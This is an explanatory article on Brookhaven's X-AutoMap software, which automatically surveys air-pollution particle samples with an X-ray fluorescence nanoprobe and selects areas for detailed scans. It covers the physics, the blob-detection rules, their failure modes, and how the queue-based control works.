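# X-AutoMap, Brookhaven's automated X-ray analysis of air pollution particles

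## Fine air particles and the X-ray microscope that maps them

X-AutoMap is software that runs an X-ray microscope, using a quick survey scan of an air pollution sample to pick out areas that may hold particles of interest, then ordering detailed scans of them without human direction. Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy site on Long Island, New York, announced it publicly on 13 October 2026 in *From 44 Hours to 10* (2026), whose title gives the reported reduction in microscope time for one sample. Carlos Deleon did much of the work as a student intern at the laboratory, and the project later earned him a job there. According to AZoNano's *Real-Time X-Ray Fluorescence Targeting Accelerates Nanoscale Pollution Particle Characterization* (2026), a reprint of the release, he began with the program's graphical interface, and the team tried the program on old data before connecting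 it to the microscope. Deleon, Gavrilov and colleagues (2025) first described the software in *Autonomous X-ray Fluorescence Mapping of Chemically Heterogeneous Systems*, a preprint of 13 November 2025, and the journal *Advanced Intelligent Discovery* later published the work. Deleon's coauthors were his mentor, Ajith Pattammattel, a staff scientist at the instrument; Dmitri Gavrilov, also of Brookhaven; and Peggy O'Day of the University of California, Merced.

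### Particles on a filter

PM2.5 refers to airborne particles of any composition that are 2.5 micrometres or less in diameter, roughly a thirtieth of the width of a human hair. They include soot from engines and fires, mineral dust from soil and roads, metal worn off brakes, sea salt, and sulphates and nitrates formed in the air from gases. A single particle is often a mixture, because particles collide and stick together and vapours condense on them.

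Researchers usually collect PM2.5 by drawing air through a few square centimetres of filter for hours or days. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory, one filter sample holds thousands of particles of varying composition. The X-AutoMap team worked with particles from city air on Teflon filters, which it mounted on silicon windows for the microscope. Deleon and colleagues found iron, silicon, copper, chromium and calcium spread unevenly among particles less than a micrometre across.

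Measuring a whole filter at once shows how much iron is on it, but not whether the iron is in a few particles or most of them, or whether those particles also contain chromium. The difference may matter for health, since a particle's toxicity depends on its detailed chemical make-up. The laboratory gives this as its reason for examining particles one at a time.

### From X-rays to elemental maps

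The microscope identifies elements by X-ray fluorescence (XRF), which leaves the sample intact. *MapsTorch*, a paper from Argonne National Laboratory on software for analysing XRF data, describes the process. An incoming X-ray knocks an electron out of an inner shell of an atom. An electron from a higher shell drops into the vacancy, and the atom emits the energy difference as a new X-ray. The spacing of the shells differs from element to element, so the energy of the emitted X-ray identifies the element. Iron emits most strongly at 6.4 kiloelectronvolts (keV), calcium at 3.7 keV and silicon at 1.7 keV.

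The incoming X-ray must carry enough energy to free the electron. Deleon and colleagues set their beam to 12 keV, which is enough for the innermost shell of every element up to arsenic. Light elements are hard to detect for a different reason. Carbon, for example, fluoresces at about 0.3 keV, and X-rays that weak hardly ever reach the detector. Soot is mostly carbon, so little of it shows up in an XRF image except the metals mixed into it.

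A detector beside the sample, at a right angle to the beam, counts the emitted X-rays and sorts them by energy, producing a spectrum, a graph with a peak for each element present at that spot. Two common methods convert the spectrum into an amount of an element such as iron. The quicker one is to add up every photon within an energy window, a narrow range around the element's line. In *Detection Sensitivity Limit of Hundreds of Atoms with X-Ray Fluorescence Microscopy*, Masteghin, Gervais and colleagues (2023) did this for one of their measurements of gallium in silicon, using a window from 9.10 to 9.40 keV. However, the window can also include photons from neighbouring elements. For example, chromium's secondary line at 5.95 keV is too close to manganese's main line at 5.90 keV for this kind of detector to separate them.

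Fitting the spectrum deals with the overlap. In the model that MapsTorch uses, each line contributes a bell curve,

$$I(E) = A \exp\left[-\frac{(E-E_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right],$$

where $E_0$ is the known energy of the line, $\sigma$ the width of the peak and $A$ its height. The program adds the curves for all the elements, together with terms for scattered X-rays and background, and looks for the heights that best reproduce the measured spectrum. An element's several lines stand in known proportions to one another, which helps to assign a shared peak. Fitting normally takes an expert's time, because the settings depend on the instrument and the sample. For choosing where to scan, Deleon and colleagues used energy windows without any fitting.

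Each spectrum describes one spot, so to make an image the instrument repeats the measurement point by point, line after line, in a back-and-forth pattern called a raster scan. Plotting the iron signal from every point gives an elemental map of iron, and the same spectra yield maps of calcium, silicon and other elements. Because all the maps come from a single scan, they line up point for point, and a researcher can see whether two elements occur in the same place. Brightness in a map represents the number of photons counted, which rises with the amount of the element under the beam, so a thick particle with a low concentration of iron can look as bright as a thin one with a high concentration.

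### Why detail takes hours

Two settings largely determine how long a map takes. Step size is the distance between neighbouring points, and dwell time is how long the beam spends on each. For a square of side $L$, with step size $s$ and dwell time $d$, the measuring time is

$$t = \left(\frac{L}{s}\right)^2 d.$$

Deleon and colleagues estimate that scanning a square 10 micrometres on a side at a resolution of 10 nanometres takes several hours of instrument time. The scan has 1,000 points along each edge, or a million in all, and with a dwell time of 10 milliseconds per point, the measuring alone takes 2.8 hours. Halving the step to 5 nanometres quadruples the number of points and raises the time to 11 hours. The square has room for only sixteen of the largest PM2.5 particles side by side. Scanning a square millimetre of filter at the original settings would take more than three years.

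Shortening the dwell time reduces the scan time only in proportion, and it makes the image noisier because X-rays arrive at the detector at random. If a point yields 100 photons on average, repeated measurements will vary by about 10 either way, or 10%. If it yields four, they will vary by about two, or 50%, which makes a faint particle hard to tell from the background.

In a step scan, the stage moves the sample, stops for a measurement and moves again. With dwell times of a few milliseconds, the stopping and starting can take longer than the measuring. A fly scan removes these pauses, though it does not change the formula above. The sample keeps moving while the detector records, and the control system assigns each short stretch of data to a position. This requires knowing the sample's position at every moment. *Reducing acquisition time and radiation damage* describes how experimenters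 at Diamond Light Source, the British synchrotron, used interferometers to control the stage position during fly scans at 15 milliseconds per point. Each point in a fly scan is slightly blurred because it averages over the distance the sample travels during the dwell. X-AutoMap's detailed scans are fly scans, typically with 50-nanometre steps and a 10-millisecond dwell, so the sample travels at 5 micrometres a second.

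### The Hard X-ray Nanoprobe

Measuring a spot a few nanometres wide in milliseconds requires a very bright X-ray source. Brookhaven's is the National Synchrotron Light Source II (NSLS-II), a ring 792 metres around in which electrons circulate at nearly the speed of light. Magnets bend or wiggle the electrons' path, which makes them give off X-rays that travel down separate beamlines to different instruments. NSLS-II had 29 beamlines in operation in March 2025 and has room for 58. X-AutoMap uses the Hard X-ray Nanoprobe (HXN) beamline, where "hard" means high-energy. Argonne has a different instrument of the same name.

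At HXN, a pair of crystals selects a single X-ray energy, and a lens then focuses the beam. Glass barely bends X-rays, so the instrument uses lenses with fine layers or rings that diffract them to a point. *Sparse X-ray spectro-tomography for high-sensitivity three-dimensional chemical imaging at the nanoscale* reports a spot about 40 nanometres wide at HXN, using a ringed lens called a Fresnel zone plate. Masteghin and colleagues used a crossed pair of layered lenses, called multilayer Laue lenses, and measured a spot 12 to 17 nanometres across, depending on the direction and the method of measurement. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Advanced Monolithic 2D Multilayer Laue Lens (MLL) Optics for Hard X-ray Nanofocusing* reports that a newer one-piece version has resolved details smaller than 10 nanometres at HXN. That result comes from ptychography, which computes an image from the way the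 sample scatters the beam. Ptychography can resolve details smaller than the spot, but an ordinary XRF map cannot, so the 12 to 17 nanometre range is a better guide for elemental maps. X-AutoMap's detailed scans use 50-nanometre steps, several times wider than that. Scanning the same areas in 10-nanometre steps would take 25 times as long.

Masteghin and colleagues measured how little of an element the instrument can detect by implanting gallium in silicon at known densities and scanning it for one second per point. The detector counted about 7.4 background photons a second, plus 0.56 for every gallium atom per square nanometre. They estimated that one second was enough to detect an isolated cluster of 3,000 atoms. In a beam spot of 171 square nanometres, such a cluster adds about ten photons to the seven of background, so the average counts with and without it are roughly two standard deviations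 apart. They lowered the limit to 650 atoms by adding up 16 points along a line of implanted atoms. In *Trace-Level Nanoscale Chemical Mapping in Complex Environmental Matrices*, Pattammattel, Root and colleagues put the limits of current X-ray nanoprobes at hundreds to tens of thousands of atoms.

These limits apply to long dwell times. At 10 milliseconds, the same 3,000 atoms would add a tenth of a photon on average, so most measurements would register none. Applying the two-standard-deviation criterion to the same count rates gives a limit somewhat above 100,000 atoms. This estimate is rough because the X-AutoMap scans used a different beam energy and detector and looked for other elements. But 100,000 iron atoms fit into a cube of iron oxide about 15 nanometres on a side, so a grain made largely of iron should show up easily when the beam hits it. A metal present only in traces may well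 be missed.

### Choosing areas by eye

Researchers cannot scan a whole filter in detail, so they scan it coarsely first and then choose which areas to map finely. A study of tungsten disulphide flakes at Brazil's Sirius synchrotron, *Anisotropic Dopant and Strain Architectures in WS2 Nanocrystals Driven by Growth Kinetics* (2026), is typical. The researchers first scanned a square 250 micrometres on a side in 5-micrometre steps, at 30 milliseconds per point, which took 75 seconds of measuring. After finding the flakes, they mapped 60-micrometre squares of the undoped samples in 0.6-micrometre steps, at half a second per point, or about 83 minutes per map. Scanning the full 250-micrometre square at those settings would have taken about a day.

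They had marked the sample beforehand with copper tape under an optical microscope, which helped them find their way around it. Masteghin and colleagues likewise laid down chromium markers and scanned for those first. An air filter has no such markers, because nobody placed the particles. A researcher looks at the survey maps, decides which bright patches deserve a closer look, enters their coordinates and starts the next scan. For a large sample the work often takes several days, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory, and the choice depends on one person's experience of what looks interesting. Deleon and colleagues call the procedure time-consuming and subjective.

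Beam time, the hours a research team is allotted at a synchrotron instrument, is scarce. Teams apply for it through peer-reviewed proposals, and Brookhaven National Laboratory's *User Access Policy* limits every proposal to a finite amount. In 2024 researchers asked for about 230,000 hours across all the beamlines and received about 88,000, according to the laboratory's *NSLS-II Strategic Plan*. More than 3,000 proposals competed, and a little over 1,100 got time. That averages roughly 80 hours per successful proposal, but the instruments are very different, so HXN's average may be higher or lower.

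Researchers who run out of hours also face a long wait. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Get Started as an NSLS-II User* lists three experiment cycles a year, with a deadline of 30 September 2026 for the January to April 2027 cycle. The allotted hours include nights, and a survey scan that finishes at three in the morning is of no use until somebody looks at it. Pattammattel wanted to put the expert's knowledge into a program so that the microscope could work "without requiring a human to steer the experiment", in the words AZoNano reprinted.

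## How the software decides which particles are of interest

X-AutoMap selects areas by the combination of elements in them. The user writes a rule such as "iron and chromium, but not silicon", and the program searches the survey maps for places that satisfy it. Deleon and colleagues call the method correlative feature detection, because it compares the maps of several elements instead of looking in a single map for bright or oddly shaped spots.

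A combination of elements often reveals more about a particle than the strength of any one signal. A bright patch in the iron map could be soil, rust or brake wear. If chromium occurs in the same place, the particle may be stainless steel, and if silicon does, a soil mineral is more likely. A researcher who looks at the maps one at a time can easily miss such combinations.

For the sample of city air, the team used maps of iron, calcium and silicon, and gave priority to areas with iron and calcium but no silicon. Deleon and colleagues consider the particles there probably man-made. They do not explain why, but most soil minerals are silicates, so soil is a less likely source of particles without silicon. This inference can be wrong either way. Limestone dust stained with iron oxide contains iron and calcium and can be entirely natural, while cement dust is man-made and rich in silicon.

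The team probably used other rules as well, since some of the particles that the microscope later scanned in detail contained all three elements mixed together. The rule against silicon would have excluded these particles, unless their silicon was too faint to register in the survey. The preprint gives the rule only as an example and does not list any others.

The paper also uses the abbreviation ROI (region of interest) for both an area of the sample chosen for a detailed scan and an energy window. Both senses occur in one sentence of the methods section, "Unfitted XRF ROI maps were used for ROI selection", where the first ROI is an energy window and the second is an area of the sample.

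### Finding blobs in each map

The survey proceeds in square tiles, usually 25 micrometres on a side. At the usual step size of 500 nanometres, a map of one tile is only 50 by 50 pixels. The largest PM2.5 particles are five pixels wide, and many of the smaller ones fit inside a single pixel. The program makes a separate map for each element and processes each one individually using OpenCV, an open-source image-processing library.

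The software starts with dilation, which thickens faint or broken signals. A small template called a kernel, often a square or a disk, passes over the image. At each position, the program sets the pixel at the kernel's centre to the highest value under the kernel (Bradski and Kaehler, 2008, *Learning OpenCV*). For example, with a kernel three pixels wide, a row of pixels with photon counts of 0, 7, 0, 5 and 0 becomes 7, 7, 7, 5 and 5, which joins two separate specks into a continuous streak.

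This is useful because the survey typically spends only 5 milliseconds on each pixel, and the resulting noise can break a faint particle into fragments too small to be counted. However, dilation adds no information, enlarges noise along with the particles, and blurs the map. With a square kernel three pixels wide, a single bright pixel grows from 500 nanometres to 1.5 micrometres across, and two particles 1 micrometre apart merge. The preprint does not give the kernel's size, so the actual blurring may be greater or smaller.

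The program next separates particles from background by thresholding, which turns pixels above a cut-off white and the rest black. A single cut-off for a whole map is hard to choose, because a low one lets in background and a high one loses faint particles. Deleon and colleagues report using adaptive thresholding but give no formula. The term usually means that the cut-off varies with the brightness of the surroundings, so that a faint particle can stand out in a dark part of the map. They found that adaptive thresholding and dilation were both critical for the PM2.5 data, in which particles are sparse and their signals uneven.

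X-AutoMap finds the particles with an OpenCV routine called SimpleBlobDetector. A blob is a connected patch of pixels. According to OpenCV's *cv::SimpleBlobDetector Class Reference*, the routine applies a series of cut-offs to the image. If the user sets a minimum of 50, a maximum of 100 and a step of 10, it produces five black-and-white images, with cut-offs of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. It outlines the connected patches in each image and calculates their centres. It then groups centres that nearly coincide from one image to another and reports each group as one blob, with a position and a size.

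The minimum distance between blobs determines how close centres must be to form a group. This setting matters most for grains that nearly touch. At a low cut-off, two such grains form a single patch with its centre between them. At a high cut-off, they separate into two patches, each with its own centre. If the minimum distance is large, the routine combines all three centres into one blob.

The user can then switch on filters that discard blobs of the wrong kind. The colour filter keeps either light or dark blobs, and the area filter removes those that are too small or too large. A third filter measures circularity,

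$$C = \frac{4\pi A}{P^2},$$

where $A$ is the blob's area and $P$ its perimeter. A circle has a circularity of 1, a square 0.79, and a rectangle three times as long as it is wide 0.59. The inertia filter also responds to elongation, with a ratio of 1 for a circle, 0.25 for an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, and almost 0 for a line. The convexity filter divides the blob's area by the area inside a rubber band stretched around it. An L made of three equal squares scores 0.86.

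These filters could remove real particles from an air sample. Soot forms branching clumps, which score low on convexity, and some dust is fibrous. A minimum area of several pixels removes the smallest particles unless dilation has enlarged them enough. OpenCV's defaults suit dark circular blobs, but particles in an elemental map normally appear as light patches on a dark background. The X-AutoMap team must therefore have changed the colour setting or inverted the maps.

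Deleon and colleagues do not give their values for these settings in the preprint, though they have published the program's code on GitHub. They tried several detection algorithms on archived data and chose SimpleBlobDetector because it handled noise well and was easy to configure for different signals. They also report that the selection of areas stayed stable over a range of settings, but give no figures for how much it changed.

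Selection depends on brightness and shape as well as chemistry, because a particle has to produce a blob that passes the filters before the program applies any rule about elements. "Not silicon" means only that the program found no silicon blob in that place, so a particle with a little silicon, too faint to cross the cut-off, counts as having none.

### Boxes, rules and merging

The program draws a standard rectangular box around each blob, in a form that the microscope's control system can use as a scan area. Because the maps line up point for point, the program can compare boxes from different elements directly. An AND rule keeps only places where both elements have a box, while a NOT rule removes places where the unwanted element has one. The program also merges overlapping boxes so that the microscope doesn't scan the same area twice.

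The preprint does not specify how much two boxes must overlap to count as being in the same place, or whether a silicon box must overlap the iron box, the calcium box or both to exclude them. Its text describes the rules before the merging, but the caption of its diagram reverses the order.

As an invented example, suppose the rule is "Fe AND Ca NOT Si", every box is 2 micrometres square and any overlap counts. A silicon box that overlaps either the iron or the calcium box excludes the pair, and merging comes last. The program has found blobs in five parts of a tile. The table gives the centres of their boxes, in micrometres from the tile's lower left corner.

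| Area | Iron box | Calcium box | Silicon box | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 4) | (4.5, 4) | none | kept |
| B | (11, 5) | none | none | dropped: no calcium |
| C | (18, 5) | (18.5, 5.5) | (18, 5.5) | dropped: silicon present |
| D | (5, 15) | (6.8, 16.8) | none | kept |
| E | (16, 16) | (16.5, 16) | (18.3, 16) | dropped: silicon box overlaps calcium box |

The rule is meant to find places like Area A, where the iron and calcium boxes overlap almost completely. Merging the two boxes gives a rectangle of 2.5 by 2 micrometres. At the usual 50-nanometre steps, the detailed scan has 2,000 points and takes 20 seconds of measuring. Area B lacks calcium, so the rule would drop it even if it were the brightest iron patch in the tile. Area C has all three elements in nearly the same place, as a grain of soil might.

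The results for D and E are more doubtful. In D, the iron and calcium boxes overlap only at a corner, in a square 0.2 micrometres on a side. In E, iron and calcium are as close together as in A, but a neighbouring silicon box extends 0.2 micrometres into the calcium box.

### Particles too close together

The two boxes in D can overlap without the particles touching. A circle leaves about a fifth of its surrounding square empty, mostly in the corners. Even if both particles were round and as wide as their boxes, they would be about 0.55 micrometres apart, and smaller particles would be farther apart. The program would keep the area anyway, and the detailed scan would show two unrelated particles.

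The merged area would also take a long time to scan. If it is the smallest rectangle that encloses both boxes, it measures 3.8 micrometres on a side and has 5,776 points, nearly three times as many as area A. Scanning the two boxes separately would take only 3,200 points. Merging shortens the scan when boxes overlap heavily, but lengthens it when they meet at a corner. On a crowded filter, a chain of overlapping boxes could merge into an area that covers a large part of the tile.

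Smaller boxes would help with D, but no box can separate two grains inside one survey pixel. Suppose an iron grain and a calcium grain, each 150 nanometres wide, lie 200 nanometres apart. If both emit X-rays while the microscope measures that pixel, the iron and calcium maps both show a signal there. The program then cannot tell the pair from a single grain containing both elements.

The beam may not hit both grains, however. Deleon and colleagues do not state how wide their beam was, but the spot that Masteghin and colleagues measured at HXN was only about a thirtieth as wide as the survey's step. If the survey's beam was similarly narrow, each measurement covered only a thin strip or a single spot within the 500-nanometre pixel, so the survey could register both grains, one or neither. "In the same place" therefore means only within about half a micrometre at best, and within a larger distance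 after dilation and boxing.

A detailed scan can correct this kind of mistake. It takes 100 measurements within the area of one survey pixel, enough to show a gap of 200 nanometres. Some of the team's detailed scans showed iron-rich grains lying beside separate grains rich in calcium or silicon. The rule had selected neighbouring grains as well as mixed ones, and the wrong guesses led to some extra scanning.

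A NOT rule's mistakes are harder to correct. The particle in area E contains iron and calcium in the same place, so it may be what the user wants, but the program drops the area because a silicon grain landed nearby. If each grain is a micrometre across, 0.8 micrometres of empty filter separate them. No detailed scan follows, so the researcher can notice the error only in the survey maps. Larger boxes and stronger dilation make an AND rule accept more areas and a NOT rule reject more, so settings chosen to catch faint mixtures will also discard more particles with silicon neighbours.

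Excluding particles that contain silicon is difficult in this experiment because silicon X-rays from the windows under the samples can reach the detector from all over the tile, whatever the particles contain. If the silicon cut-off were too low, this background would form blobs and the rule could reject good particles, while too high a cut-off would treat soil grains as free of silicon. Deleon and colleagues report that their rules let users suppress areas dominated by the background while still capturing the particles they wanted. They attribute the background to a silicon-rich filter substrate, but the filter is Teflon, which is made of carbon and fluorine, so the windows are a likelier source.

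A particle can also absorb some of the X-rays that its own silicon emits. *Synchrotron-based X-ray Fluorescence Ghost Imaging* (2023), which reconstructed images of metal wires from patterned X-ray illumination, lists such self-absorption among its sources of error. Low-energy X-rays, such as silicon's, are absorbed most. Silicon on the far side of an iron-rich particle may therefore go undetected, and the particle would pass a rule meant to exclude particles that contain silicon.

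### Photons in the wrong window

The energy window used to map one element can also contain photons from another. In the ghost-imaging experiment, for example, the image of iron contained a faint trace of the plastic capillary that held the wires, which the paper attributes to the long tails of other elements' lines.

In the example rule, potassium is the most obvious source of confusion. Its secondary line, at 3.59 keV, is only 0.1 keV below calcium's main line, and this type of detector records peaks at least about that wide. The secondary line is roughly a tenth as strong as potassium's main one, so a particle that yields 300 photons in the main line would add about 30 near calcium's, many of them inside a calcium window. Wood smoke is rich in potassium, so a smoke particle with some iron in it could satisfy "Fe AND Ca" without containing any calcium. Manganese can be mistaken for iron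 in the same way, since its secondary line at 6.49 keV almost coincides with iron's main line.

Calcium can add a little to the silicon signal. An X-ray entering a silicon detector can knock an electron out of a silicon atom, which then emits an X-ray of 1.74 keV. If that X-ray escapes, the detector records the original photon's energy as 1.74 keV too low. For calcium, this produces a faint "escape peak" at 1.95 keV, just above silicon's line, and a wide silicon window would include part of it. This is likely to affect only very calcium-rich particles, but they might then be excluded for silicon they do not contain.

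The simplest of several ways to deal with such overlaps is to narrow the energy window. *Chemical element mapping by x-ray ghost fluorescence* (2021) did this where cobalt's main line overlapped iron's secondary line, counting only photons at energies outside the overlap. Holders and slits in the apparatus also contained iron, which created a background problem like the one with the silicon windows, so the researchers repeated the measurements without the object and subtracted the result. X-AutoMap's users could in principle do the same with an empty silicon window. Narrowing the energy window works less well for potassium and calcium, because their peaks are so close that avoiding one means losing much of the other, and the survey detects too few photons to discard many.

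Another remedy is to estimate the neighbouring peak's contribution and subtract it. *A Fast Automatic Method for Deconvoluting Macro X-ray Fluorescence Data* (2022) gives an example from the painting *The Virgin of the Rocks*, where researchers used zinc to trace hidden drawing lines. Copper's secondary line is close to zinc's main one. The paper shows a zinc map made from the energy window alone, another with copper subtracted by hand, and others in which software separated the peaks by fitting. Fitting also depends on someone's judgement of which elements the sample may contain, and two of the fitted maps differ in whether nickel was on that list.

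Full fitting accounts for the most sources of error at once. The model in *MapsTorch* includes scattered X-rays, background, the tails of the peaks and escape peaks. Its developers tested the software on about 1,200 old datasets from Argonne's synchrotron and found that it could fit spectra without good starting values. They suggest that other programs could use its functions for tasks such as controlling an experiment. A survey tile has only 2,500 spectra, so fitting them before choosing areas seems feasible. However, a 5-millisecond spectrum of a faint particle may contain too few photons for any fit to be reliable.

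Deleon and colleagues do not explain why they left the maps unfitted. Energy windows may be good enough for picking out areas to examine. The detailed scans record a full spectrum at every point, so a researcher can fit those afterwards and find, for example, that a signal attributed to calcium came from potassium. As with neighbouring particles, this later check can correct a mistake only if the mistake led to a scan.

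### Why the team chose rules

Deleon and colleagues chose written rules over a machine-learning model partly because rules need no training data. Other groups have trained models to recognise promising particles, but someone must first collect and label examples, perhaps again for each new kind of sample. With X-AutoMap, a researcher who knows what combination to look for can start at once.

Rules are also easy to read. If the program picks an area under "Fe AND Cr NOT Si", a researcher can check the three maps and see which boxes led to the choice. Another team that applies the same rule and settings to the same survey should get the same areas. It would be hard to guarantee this if people chose by eye, even if the same person chose on two different days.

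Users can also adjust the brightness and area limits in the program's graphical interface, which draws the resulting boxes over the elemental maps before any detailed scan begins. The team used the interface on archived data and again at the microscope, where signals varied across the sample. Users can try a different rule on an existing survey without using extra beam time, if the survey detected the elements the rule uses.

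The drawback is that someone must know in advance what to look for. A rule can require, forbid or ignore each of the five elements that varied among the particles, which allows 211 rules that require at least one element. The team based its selection on the maps of iron, calcium and silicon. A particle of copper and chromium without enough of those three elements would have produced no box in any of the three maps, so the software could not have selected it, however unusual it was. A person looking through all the maps might have noticed it.

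## How the microscope runs by itself, and in what sense it is autonomous

Once a user has chosen the elements and written a rule, X-AutoMap can run for hours without an operator, applying the rule to one tile of a sample after another. It surveys each tile, selects areas and scans them in detail.

### From one tile to the next

The tiles are small because HXN moves the sample during a scan with piezo motors, which use materials that change shape slightly under a voltage. These motors are very precise but can move the sample only a short distance, so a single scan covers at most 25 by 25 micrometres. Deleon and colleagues typically examine areas 100 to 200 micrometres on a side, which takes 16 to 64 tiles.

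Some particles inevitably lie across a border between tiles. If round particles of diameter $d$ fall at random on a large grid of tiles of side $L$, the share that touch a border is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{d}{L}\right)^2.$$

With 25-micrometre tiles, about 8% of particles 1 micrometre wide and 19% of the largest PM2.5 particles cross a tile border. The survey of each tile shows only part of such a particle. The program may scan it in two pieces, which the graphical interface can later stitch together, or miss it because neither piece passes the area filter. A particle with its iron on one side of the border and its calcium on the other would fail an AND rule requiring both elements in both tiles. Overlapping the tiles slightly would help, but Deleon and colleagues describe them only as adjacent.

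A cycle starts with the survey scan of one tile. When the scan ends, a signal in the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System (EPICS) starts the detection program. EPICS is a set of software tools for building control systems that are spread over many computers. Programs in such a system exchange information through process variables, which are named pieces of data such as the position of a motor or the state of a detector. X-AutoMap monitors one of these variables, so nobody has to watch for the end of the scan.

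The program then makes the elemental maps, saves them as image files and searches them for the combination in the user's rule. It writes the resulting boxes into a scan plan in JSON, a plain-text format for named values. The plan contains the motor positions, the size of each scan and the detector settings.

To get the motor positions, the program converts each box's position in the image to a position on the sample. In the invented example above, the merged box for area A extends from 3 to 5.5 micrometres across the tile and from 3 to 5 micrometres up it. If the tile's lower left corner is at motor positions of 100 and 50 micrometres, the detailed scan must run from 103 to 105.5 micrometres on the first axis and from 53 to 55 on the second.

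X-AutoMap submits the plan to the Bluesky Queue Server, a program that runs scans from a waiting list. Detailed scanning typically starts less than a minute after the survey ends. When the microscope has scanned all the chosen areas in the tile, the system starts again on the next tile.

The cycle repeats until it meets the user's chosen stopping condition: a target area, a total scan time or a number of areas scanned. The team used a target area for its sample of city air. With either of the other conditions, the run may end before the microscope reaches the last tiles. Because the program works through the tiles in sequence, the missed tiles would lie together in one part of the sample. If the particles are unevenly spread, the scanned ones may not represent the whole sample well.

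Deleon and colleagues describe the order of the scans in two ways. According to their methods section, the program completes the detailed scans in one tile before surveying the next, but in their account of the city air experiment, it surveys the whole 200-micrometre square first. The order would matter to a user who is short of time, because a complete survey would let the user compare candidates from the whole sample and scan the most promising ones first. If the program goes tile by tile, it has to use beam time on the first tile without any information about the other 63.

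### Bluesky and its queue

NSLS-II developed Bluesky, an open-source Python framework for running experiments, as a common system for its beamlines. In *Bluesky Queue Server for Beamline Control at NSLS-II*, Gavrilov, who is also one of X-AutoMap's authors, Caswell and colleagues explain how Bluesky's parts work together. One layer represents each motor or detector as a Python object and can communicate with the hardware through EPICS. The experimenter writes the steps of a measurement as a plan, and a component called the Run Engine carries them out.

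Researchers traditionally started each plan by typing a command, which many visiting scientists found unintuitive. The queue server keeps a list of plans and runs them in order. Several programs can connect to it at once and add, change, move or remove plans at any time, or pause the one that is running. X-AutoMap can add scans while a person watches the same queue from another program and removes any that look pointless.

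The queue server also makes it safer to leave the microscope unattended. Some of the beamlines' earlier graphical programs ran the interface and the instrument control in a single process, and Gavrilov and colleagues report that these programs were unreliable. The two now run separately, so if X-AutoMap crashed during the night, the microscope could still finish the scans already in the queue, though nothing would select areas in the next tile.

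The queue normally stops when a scan fails, so one fault at midnight could leave the microscope idle until morning. Users can set the queue to ignore failures, but then a fault that affects every scan could spoil the rest of the night's data. Deleon and colleagues report that the system remained stable through several test sessions, but they do not give the number of failures or the setting they used.

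### What people still do

Someone still has to collect the particles, mount them and put the sample in the microscope. A photograph accompanying Brookhaven National Laboratory's announcement shows Deleon demonstrating how to load a sample at HXN.

Robots may eventually take over this part of the work at some instruments. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Do Robots Dream of Electron Beams?* describes a prototype robot for another NSLS-II beamline, where measuring a holder of 10 to 30 samples takes only five to ten minutes. The robot handled samples 195 times overnight without an error, although the X-ray measurements in between were simulated. Such a robot would help less at HXN because a single air sample occupied the microscope for about 10 hours.

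Before a run, the user selects the elements and their energy windows, writes the rule, adjusts the brightness and area limits in the graphical interface, and sets the step sizes, dwell times and stopping condition. These choices determine much of what the microscope finds.

People also have to interpret the images. X-AutoMap can detect where iron and calcium boxes overlap, but it cannot determine whether the particle came from a brake pad or a cement works. After the run, the interface displays the survey and detailed maps stitched together, with the boxes drawn on top, so that a researcher can check what the program selected and skipped.

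### Attended and unattended runs

The team's tests on archived data used no microscope time, but they could check only the detection. Only tests on the instrument or a simulation of it can check whether the signal arrives on time, the motors go to the right place and the queue accepts the plans.

Users at the microscope can change the program's settings during a session and add revised scan plans to the queue. Deleon and colleagues found this particularly useful when they moved to a part of the sample with different signals. For example, a brightness limit that suits a sparse area may produce far too many boxes in a crowded one.

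The team also ran the program unattended overnight. The user's settings then have to work for every tile, including tiles that nobody has seen yet. If the limits are too strict for the second half of the sample, the program will keep missing particles there until someone comes back. Adaptive thresholding allows for some of the variation in brightness, but the procedure stays the same.

How much a user loses by leaving the run unattended depends on the sample. On an evenly covered filter, settings that work for the first few tiles will probably work for the rest, so there is little reason to stay up. An unfamiliar or patchy sample is better suited to an interactive session, at least until the user has seen some detailed scans and confirmed that the rule is finding the right kind of particle.

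### Automated or autonomous?

Brookhaven's announcement has "Automation" in its title, while the paper's title begins with "Autonomous". Masa Fukuto, a scientist at NSLS-II, distinguished the two terms in *Autonomous X-ray Scattering Experiments at NSLS-II* (Fukuto, 2022), a talk to a workshop on automating experiments. He defined automation as the ability to repeat predefined tasks precisely and reliably, with an assembly line as his example. An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, can learn, decide and adapt.

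By this definition X-AutoMap is partly autonomous. Unlike an assembly line, it decides, in the sense that it works out from fresh data where to scan next. The user doesn't know beforehand where the detailed scans will be or how many there will be, and the same settings will produce different scans on another sample. The program also adapts, to the extent that it places its scans where it finds particles.

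However, the detailed scans do not affect X-AutoMap's later selections, and the program never revises its own rule. If the detailed scans in the first ten tiles showed that most of the supposed calcium was really potassium, a researcher would narrow the energy window or change the rule. X-AutoMap would process the eleventh tile exactly as it did the first, and scan more potassium. Deleon and colleagues call the system closed-loop, meaning that measurements feed back into the control of the instrument. This is accurate for the survey scans, but the results of the detailed scans go only to the researcher.

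Fukuto's own examples have a fuller kind of feedback. They come from X-ray scattering, which measures how a material deflects the beam, and use a program called gpCAM to choose each measurement. The program fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the data collected so far. For every position $x$ that it could measure next, the model provides an estimate of the signal and an uncertainty. The program then picks

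$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_x a(x),$$

where the acquisition function $a(x)$ is a score for how useful a measurement at $x$ would be. For a general survey, $a(x)$ is simply the uncertainty, so the beam goes to wherever the model knows least. To trace boundaries, the program gives extra weight to places where the estimated signal changes steeply, and to find the best material it favours places where the estimate is high. Each new measurement changes the model and therefore the next choice.

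In one experiment, the researchers used this method on a film of polymer-coated nanorods. The coating speed varied along one direction of the film, and the surface underneath varied along the other. The program surveyed the film for four hours, taking about 500 measurements, then spent 11 hours on the most promising parts. The team identified the coating speed that gave the most orderly arrangement of rods. Fukuto estimated that measuring the whole film on a grid at the finest resolution would have taken 11 days.

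People set the goal here too, by choosing which signal to model and how to score a measurement. Unlike X-AutoMap, the program improves its model of the sample as it measures. This is a great advantage if the signal varies smoothly, as it often does across a film, because each measurement then helps predict the signal nearby. Particles on a filter are scattered more or less at random, so finding iron in one spot reveals little about a spot 5 micrometres away. A survey scan followed by a fixed rule may therefore be a sensible way to search for them.

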